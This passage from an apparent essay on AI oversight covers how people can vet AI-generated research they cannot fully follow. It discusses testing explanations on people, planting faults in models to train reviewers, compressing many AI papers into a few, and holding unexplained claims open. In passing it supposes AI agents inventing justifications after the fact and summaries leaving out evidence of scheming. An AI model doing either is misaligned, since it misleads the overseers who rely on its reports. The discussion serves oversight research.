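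*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment on learning from machine-made rules, in which explanations helped only within a "cognitive window". People given rules outside this window did significantly worse than people who learned without help. An explanation falls outside the window if, for example, it takes more effort to absorb than the problem takes to solve.

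AI systems are not necessarily good judges of what will teach people. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose a test that rules out about half of the possible faults, whatever the result. The researchers had language models write explanations of this strategy and used other models to help grade them. The AI judges rated the model-written explanations higher than templates that had successfully taught people in earlier studies.

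The 144 people in the final analysis learned no more from the AI's explanations than from practicing alone. This was also true when they looked for blockages in water pipes or a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works. Short explanations by experts did help people who had done well on their first problem, but the researchers found this only by looking at subgroups afterwards. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones may write better explanations. The study is still a good reason to test explanations on people rather than on other AI systems.

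Safety reviewers could use Michie's standard in a similar way. Suppose an AI proposes a new classification of misleading behavior. Researchers could teach it to half of a group of reviewers, then ask the whole group to look for faults the researchers had planted in models. If the trained reviewers found more faults, the classification would have proved useful, even if nobody could yet say why it works.

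When reviewers are tested on planted faults, the correct answers must come from a source other than the AI being judged. Otherwise, reviewers could score well by learning to make the same mistakes as the AI. The planted faults may also differ from those that arise naturally in a more capable model. A classification that helps people find the kinds of fault it lists might distract them from kinds it omits.

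### Condensing the research

Overseers may be able to follow each of an AI's papers but have far too many to read. They could ask an AI to select the most important ones, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this requires trusting the AI's selection. They propose *compactification*, in which an agent writes a small number of new papers that capture the findings of the larger body of research.

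To score the new papers, a second agent reads only them and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. Suppose there are 500 original papers, and the second agent can guess 60% of their conclusions without help. If it gets 90% right after reading five new papers, those five contain much of what the 500 found. Developers could use this score to train the first agent to write better summaries, and human reviewers would have five papers to check instead of 500.

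A high score shows that the new papers are faithful to the old ones, but not that either set is correct. If all 500 papers rely on the same false theory, an excellent summary will reproduce their false conclusions. The author doesn't even score higher for mentioning the theory if the second agent already assumes it.

Averages can also hide exceptions. If 499 papers report no sign of scheming and one reports a clear case, leaving out the exception lowers the summary's score by only 0.2%. Developers could give more weight to surprising or dangerous findings, but someone has to decide which findings those are.

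The new papers might also be informative only to another AI. Language models sometimes respond to words in ways that make no sense to people. For example, a request for a "lack" answer produced a short one. Overseers could guard against this by having people make some of the predictions, which would be slower but would combine the proposal with Michie's standard. Bowkis and colleagues present compactification as an idea for future research, so nobody yet knows how well it would work.

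### Holding a claim open

When overseers can't understand a claim, they can record it, work out what would follow if it were true, test those consequences, and return to it later. Until then, they neither dismiss the claim nor act as if it were true.

The record should be complete before the tests begin. Chen and colleagues froze their agents' mini-papers before anyone saw the results, so that an agent couldn't invent a justification afterwards. An overseer could do the same with an unexplained claim by asking the AI in advance for specific predictions, especially ones that are unlikely under existing theories. The record should also name a reviewer and a date or event that prompts the review, because an open claim may otherwise be forgotten.

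Some claims become easier to test with time. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now run experiments on ideas about deceptive AI that were purely theoretical when first proposed. Records of failed attempts can also help. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents automatically recorded every dead end, whereas human scientists usually publish only their successes. If a claim looks wrong because one experiment used a poorly chosen setting, a later researcher can find the record and try again.

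A few successful predictions may not be enough when an AI produces claims in bulk. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unexplained claims are true, and each claim makes one prediction. If every true claim passes and each false one has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 false claims will pass along with the 10 true ones, so about one in six of the claims that pass is true. Testing a second, independent prediction with the same odds would leave two or three false claims, and about 80% of the remaining claims would be true. This method works only if the claims make testable predictions, and some conceptual claims about safety may not make any for years.

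Overseers can most easily leave a claim undecided when nothing depends on it yet. If a company is about to release a model, leaving a warning or a safety argument undecided has the same immediate effect as rejecting it, so overseers still have to compare the harm of wrongly accepting it with the harm of wrongly rejecting it.

Overseers also need to control how AI systems use the record. Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on the logs of earlier research. An agent trained on an unexplained claim might rely on it, and later work might depend on an idea that no overseer has accepted. Labeling the claim as unconfirmed would help, but overseers would also need to check whether agents' new results still hold without it.
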